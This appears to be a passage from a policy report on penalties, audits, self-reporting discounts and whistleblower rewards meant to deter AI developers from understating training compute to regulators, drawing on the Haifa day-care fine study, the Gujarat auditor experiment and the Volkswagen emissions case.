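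Suppose understating compute would earn a manager a bonus of 200,000 euros for an on-time release, but would cost them 5 million euros in future earnings if it were discovered. At an 18% probability of discovery, the expected loss is 900,000 euros and the manager should refuse. At 1%, it is 50,000 euros and the manager can expect to gain by lying. As with the fines, personal risk therefore adds a good deal of deterrence against large understatements and little against small ones. The manager may also expect to have changed jobs before the Commission acts.

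Many of the engineers who prepare the figure would gain nothing by helping to misreport it, so any real chance of exposure is a reason for them to refuse. A company that needs many people to hide a training run has to persuade all of them.

The objection with the best-known evidence is that a small fine can make an offence more common. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa between January and June 1998. When parents came after the four o'clock closing time, a teacher had to stay behind. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four charged nothing. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels or a parking fine of 75 shekels.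 In the seventeenth week the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups about doubled at the day-care centres that fined parents for them, and stayed high after the fine ended. They changed little at the other centres. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not decide between them. Parents may have worried that a centre would expel a child who was often collected late, then learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. Or they may have stopped seeing the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse and started seeing it as a service they could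 buy.

Either explanation could apply to compute reporting. No developer has yet paid a fine for a false compute figure, so companies can still imagine severe consequences. After a first fine at 5% of the maximum, they might expect milder ones. Under SB 53, a company with $10 billion in revenue might come to treat a $1 million penalty as a fee for not publishing.

The study is weaker evidence for this than its fame suggests. It covered only ten day-care centres, and the researchers accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. Teachers recorded who came late, so the experiment tested a tiny S with p at 100%. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2019) described the same situation to people in an online survey, and in its initial results the fine reduced the lateness that people expected of themselves. It also did not find the change in moral attitudes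 that Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. But the subjects only imagined being late, and people may describe themselves as more responsive to a fine than they are.

A parent who paid the 10-shekel day-care fine had settled the matter, but a developer that pays an EU fine cannot keep its false figure. It must still notify the Commission and carry out the duties it avoided, and the Commission can fine it again if it does not. The fine also comes with a public finding that the company broke the law. SB 53 is closer to the day-care case, because a company that pays its penalty attracts little further official attention unless the Attorney General sues again. Even there, the main problem is the size of the penalty rather than a change in attitudes, since one penalty costs less than compliance whenever the gain exceeds 1 million dollars.

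## Changing the penalties when they fall short

When the expected sanction, p × S, is smaller than the gain from a false figure, a lawmaker can raise either factor. Raising S takes only a vote, but raising p takes auditors, investigators or informants, who cost money every year. Some of that spending is worthwhile because p is so low for small lies. Deterring a developer that gains 5 million euros takes a sanction of 500 million if the chance of punishment is 1%, and 50 million if it is 10%.

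### Fines that grow by the day

Several recent US proposals would fine developers for each day of a violation. One is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on September 24, 2026. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). It would also require developers to share new models with the federal government before release, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026).

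Neither account mentions a duty to report training compute. If both accounts are complete, the penalty would apply to a false compute figure only indirectly, for example if the board's standards required the figure or if a developer used it to claim that its model was exempt. The $250,000 figure comes from a single trade news site, so it is worth checking against the bill.

Much can depend on how a bill is drafted. Warner's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require a developer to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The fine would be at least $100,000 for each day that a model was available in violation. The bill covers models that perform well at dangerous tasks, whatever their training compute, so a developer would gain nothing by understating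 compute.

The same bill would make the attorney general warn a developer and wait seven days before starting a case. A developer that withdrew the model and gave access within those seven days would pay nothing. A developer could therefore hide a model until somebody noticed, then comply and keep what it had earned.

A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set up a federal testing programme for the most powerful AI systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance (Legisletter's *S. 2938*). The bill uses training compute to define which systems it covers, and developers would have to hand over code, training data, weights and other technical material on request (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A developer that understated its training compute to stay out of the programme would risk the daily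 fine for as long as it sold the model.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. New York legislators have proposed a "RAISE Act 2.0" with fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

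If the penalty is d dollars a day and the violation lasts n days, deterrence requires p × d × n > G, so n must exceed G / (p × d). The table applies this to a gain of $5 million and a single violation, using the earlier estimates of p for a tenfold and a 30% understatement. The calculation assumes a court imposes the maximum penalty, or the minimum where the bill sets one. It does not account for the seven-day grace period.

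| Proposal | Penalty per day | Days needed if p = 18% | Days needed if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's July bill | At least $100,000 | 278 | 5,000 |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Up to $250,000 | 111 | 2,000 |
| FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million | 28 | 500 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million | 28 | 500 |
| RAISE Act 2.0, first violation | Up to $1 million | 28 | 500 |

Daily fines work well against concealment because the fine grows while the developer keeps earning. They work less well when most of the gain comes early. In the earlier example, a two-month head start in the EU was worth 80 million euros to the large developer, but 60 days of fines at $250,000 a day come to $15 million. The law must also treat the violation as continuing until the developer corrects the figure. Otherwise, a developer could argue that it lied on one day and owes one day's fine.

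None of these proposals is law. Warner asked the Senate to pass the September bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the next Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

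### Fines tied to the gain

A fine set as a multiple of the gain, S = m × G, deters only if m is greater than 1/p, where p is the chance of punishment. The multiple must be at least 5.6 if that chance is 18%, and more than 100 if it is 1%. Existing laws use much smaller multiples. The US criminal limit is twice the gain. The EU's market abuse regulation, which covers offences such as insider trading, requires member states to allow fines on companies of at least three times the profit.

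Because the gain is so hard to prove, a drafter could base the fine on sales of the model whose compute was hidden, which appear in the company's accounts. If the model brings in 300 million euros a month and the developer conceals its compute for two years, a fine of 20% of sales over that period would be 1.44 billion euros. At an 18% chance of punishment, the expected sanction is about 259 million, which exceeds the 80 million gained by avoiding a delay in the EU but not the 305 million gained by avoiding one worldwide. The Commission could not impose such a fine on a company with a turnover of 20 billion unless legislators raised the cap, which is 600 million for a company of that size.

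Courts also limit how far a fine can exceed the harm. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller had tried to leave the United States with $357,144 in cash without declaring it. The Supreme Court held that taking all of it would be grossly disproportionate, because the money was lawful and the only harm was that the government lacked information. A developer that had underreported the training compute of a harmless model would make the same argument. The government could answer that the false figure let the developer avoid safety duties as well as paperwork. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also bars disproportionate penalties, so a fine of 100 times the gain would probably fail in both US and EU courts, even if the calculation behind it were correct.

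### Developers that cannot pay

Raising a fine above what the offender owns does not deter them any further. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed people who cause harm but cannot pay for all of it. They treat any liability above their assets as equal to their assets, and so take too little care.

A start-up with 10 million euros in the bank would lose all of it to a fine of either 15 million or 150 million. If hiding a training run would gain it 5 million, it breaks even at a 50% chance of punishment under either fine. Raising the cap on fines would increase the penalty only for developers that can pay more.

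A lawmaker can address this by making a parent company or controlling investor liable, or by requiring a developer to post a bond before a large run. A bond of 30 million euros would lower the start-up's break-even probability to 12.5%, because the start-up would then have 40 million to lose. But the bond would also tie up money that an honest start-up needs for chips. A ban on selling the model costs the public less and takes away the asset that matters most to a young AI company, but it comes too late if the company has already failed.

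The 15 million euro cap in Article 101 is too low for start-ups with rich investors but few sales. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which it says was last valued at $32 billion. The cap is about 0.05% of that valuation. The RAISE Act 2.0 would address this gap by covering any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, as PYMNTS reports. Lawmakers could also base the cap on that spending. A 3% cap would be $30 million for a developer that spent $1 billion. Developers would also find it harder to disguise spending than to postpone revenue.

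### Lower penalties for developers that correct themselves

Regulators can learn about misreporting with little effort when developers confess. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that an authority can reward confession without weakening deterrence by charging those who report themselves a guaranteed fine equal to, or just below, the expected sanction for those who keep quiet.

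For the developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros and a tenfold understatement, the expected sanction is 18% of 600 million, or 108 million. Suppose the Commission charges 107 million to any such developer that comes forward. A developer that has already lied now saves 1 million in expectation by confessing. A developer deciding whether to lie still expects to lose about 107 million, so the discount hardly changes that decision. The Commission saves the cost of investigating those who confess, and can start supervising their models years earlier. A risk-averse developer also benefits, because it swaps a small chance of a much larger fine for a known payment it can plan for.

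The scheme fails when the discount is too large. If the Commission cut the fine by 90%, to 60 million, a developer that stood to gain 80 million from an earlier EU release could lie, confess, pay the fine and keep 20 million. Without the discount, it would have expected to lose 28 million.

A developer that understates its compute by 30% faces an expected sanction of only 6 million, so it would confess only if the fine were lower than that. If it confesses, it must also begin the tests it skipped, and it may lose customers. If this costs it 10 million, it will stay silent even if the Commission waives the whole fine. The fine for confessing must therefore rise with the size of the lie, since a flat 6 million would be far less than the expected sanction for a tenfold understatement. Even then, such a scheme would probably bring in few of the small cases that outsiders cannot detect.

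Once a developer receives a request for its training logs, p is much higher than 18%, so a fine based on 18% is too low. The grace period in Warner's July bill is an extreme case of this, because it forgives developers after the authority has found them.

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced fines for companies that report their own violations. A company that finds a violation through its own checks and discloses it, normally within 21 days, can avoid the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule, so the company has little to gain from breaking it first and confessing later. Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that facilities that reported themselves went on to improve their compliance. These facilities chose to come forward, so they may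 have been more willing to improve than the rest.

Article 101 of the AI Act has no rule of this kind. The Commission could publish one as guidance, much as it did with its leniency programme for cartels, but the Act gives it no express power to take back the gain.

### Auditors the developer does not choose

Developers are most likely to confess to misreporting when they expect someone to find out. California's SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Enforcement depends on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Outside audits are the usual remedy, and the best evidence about how to organise them comes from factories in western India.

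Gujarat requires its most polluting plants to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions. Until 2009, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's regulator, that changed this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a sample of the measurements without warning the auditor. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

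Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, while the researchers' own measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the usual spread between plants). Most of the cut came from the worst polluters, which had reason to fear that the regulator would close them.

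The regulator's legal penalties did not change during the experiment. Better information alone raised p, and factories responded. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the results can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements.

AI developers will soon face similar audits. Illinois will require them yearly from 2028. California has enacted SB 813, under which a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors (IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The federal proposals would more readily allow the old Gujarat arrangement. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Washington would let developers pay their evaluators directly as long as the pay did not depend on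 the findings, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

Banning contracts that link auditors' pay to their results is a weak safeguard, because auditors know that a client can still hire someone else next year. The FRONTIER Act would go further by having Congress's audit office report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the developers, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. A yearly report could reveal that auditors had become too close to developers, but only after they had signed off on some false figures.

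An audit also has to cover compute. Public descriptions of these schemes focus on safety practices and dangerous incidents. Under Anthropic's draft, for instance, an evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of catastrophe, and a false compute figure would not count as one. An auditor told to check compute would use the cluster's job records for the year to list every large run, then recalculate the total for each from the logs and cloud bills. The list would matter most, because it would expose a run the developer had never declared.

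Suppose such audits raised the chance of detecting a 30% understatement from 6.5%, the middle of the earlier range, to 50%. The auditor's copies of the logs might also raise the chance of proof from 30% to 60%. With the chance of punishment after proof still at 45%, p would rise from about 0.9% to

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.45 = 13.5%.

A fine of 30 million euros, 5% of the large developer's maximum, would then have an expected cost of about 4 million, still less than a gain of 5 million. A fine of 60 million would be enough, so if the Commission had good audits, it could deter small understatements with fines at a tenth of the maximum, though even the maximum is barely enough without them.

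If a compute audit cost 500,000 euros, it would add about 0.2% to the cost of a model that took 234 million euros to develop. The larger difficulty is that too few people can do the work. Random assignment needs several auditors who could each take any client, but few firms understand training clusters, and many of those would like to sell other services to the developers they audit. An authority could still choose the auditor itself, pay from a levy on developers, and have a second team recalculate one run in five. Industry has already objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing duties in an earlier House draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Developers are reasonably worried about secrets, because the logs that prove a compute figure also reveal how a company trains its models.

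### What Volkswagen hid, and who paid

The Volkswagen scandal shows that companies can cheat despite enormous fines when detection looks unlikely. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

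US law already allowed civil penalties of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in the government's first notice. Volkswagen cheated anyway, presumably because its managers thought nobody would find out.

For about five years nobody did. Then the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagen models far exceeded the limit. California's air regulator pressed the company for an explanation, and Volkswagen offered technical excuses and a recall that did not fix the problem. According to the Justice Department's account, an employee finally told the regulator about the software in August 2015, against his supervisors' instructions. Volkswagen formally admitted using it in September, after the US authorities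 had threatened not to approve its 2016 models.

Anyone with the right equipment can measure a car's emissions on the road, but a buyer of an AI model cannot check its training compute in the same way, because the finished model carries no reliable trace of the operations that went into it. Compute enforcement must therefore rely more on employees like the one who spoke up at Volkswagen in August 2015, and on threats like regulators' refusal to approve new cars, which made the company admit the truth before any court had imposed a fine.

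Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties. Compensation, buybacks and repairs cost it far more, bringing the total above 30 billion euros. German prosecutors ordered it to pay 1 billion euros in 2018. Of that, 5 million was a fine, the most the law allowed, and 995 million recovered the company's economic benefit. The low cap on the fine mattered little because prosecutors could also take the gain, a power the Commission lacks under Article 101.

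Punishments for individuals in the Volkswagen emissions scandal came slowly and varied widely. US courts sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years. Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, received a suspended sentence and a 1.1 million euro payment order in 2023. In 2025, almost ten years after the scandal broke, a German court convicted four more former managers and sent two of them to prison. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive when the scandal broke, resigned in 2015, but his trial began only in 2024 and soon stopped because of his health. Insurers paid about 270 million of the 288 million euros that Volkswagen recovered in damages claims against its former executives.

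### Signatures and rewards

The RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify a developer's filings. This addresses a problem in the Volkswagen cases, where senior people could say they did not know about the wrongdoing. The requirement is modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron accounting scandal. Under that act, a US chief executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report risks up to 20 years in prison.

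Signing a false report does not guarantee that an executive will be convicted. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under that rule, was acquitted in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to their part in the fraud. There is also little reason to think that signing in itself makes people more honest. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people are more truthful if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom, but the journal retracted it in 2021 over fabricated data.

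A certificate is useful in practice because the signer has to check the figures first. A compute certificate could state that the officer has compared the reported total with the utilisation logs and the cloud bills. An officer who signed without doing so would be telling a lie that is simple to prove, whatever the rules on synthetic data. However, executives would demand legal opinions before signing, and some would pass the duty down to an engineer with less power to refuse. The law should therefore name the position whose holder must sign, and it could bar the company and its insurers from paying the officer's fine.

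Rewards give employees who rank below the person signing the compute report a reason to expose misreporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. The EU's whistleblower directive protects informants but offers them no reward.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where informants can claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. The gap is large, though the two groups also differ in other ways. If rewards raised the chance of detecting a tenfold understatement from 45% to 70%, p would rise from about 18% to 27%, above the 24% at which the large developer broke even with a likely fine of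 30 million euros paid after four years.

A whistleblower's reward is a share of the fine, so it is large only when the fine is. At 10% to 30%, a fine of 30 million euros yields a reward of 3 to 9 million, which might make up for a lost career in AI. A single California violation would yield at most $300,000, and would not qualify for a reward under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule. Rewards also attract weak tips and could tempt an employee to delay reporting while a daily fine grows. Drafters can reduce the risk of delay by cutting the reward of anyone who waits.

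### What harsh penalties can cost

Heavier penalties can lower p, the probability that a violator is punished. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argued that juries want more certainty before imposing a severe penalty, so raising the penalty can make conviction less likely. A regulator that expects a long court battle over every large fine may likewise be less likely to impose one. If doubling the fine halves the chance that the regulator imposes it, the expected fine stays the same.

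Harsh penalties also encourage honest developers to report too much. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) makes this argument about banks, which must report suspicious payments. When the fine for missing one is very high, banks report almost everything, and the useful reports become hard to find. Something similar could happen near a compute threshold. Epoch AI counted 33 models that it thought had passed 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that might have. If the developers of all 22 notified out of caution, the AI Office would have two-thirds more models to supervise with the same staff. This is a smaller problem than in banking, because there are fewer models and a developer that notifies takes on burdensome duties. Penalizing overstatement as well would make things worse for cautious developers, who could then be punished for erring in either direction.

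Outside researchers worry more about the loss of openness. A developer that could be fined millions a day for an inaccurate statement has a reason to withhold details like those that let outsiders calculate Llama 3.1's compute, and to tell its engineers not to write down totals that a lawyer has not seen. Punishing a missing record at least as severely as an honestly mistaken one would remove much of that incentive and preserve the evidence that audits need.

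Developers may also leave a market if fines are too high. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because it found the regulatory environment unpredictable. Meta was mainly concerned about data protection law, not fines for false figures, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose a company earns 5 million euros a year in profit from the EU before spending 3 million on compliance. It stays if it expects to lose less than 2 million a year to penalties. An honest company with a 1% yearly chance of being fined 15 million by mistake expects to lose 150,000 a year, so it stays. If the fine were 300 million, the expected loss would be 3 million and the company would leave.

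That calculation depends on the chance of punishing an honest mistake, so large fines are safer alongside a clear good-faith rule. If the rule cut that chance from 1% to 0.1%, the same company could accept the risk of a 300 million euro fine, because its expected loss would fall to 300,000 euros. The rule would help a dishonest company much less, provided that auditors had its logs.
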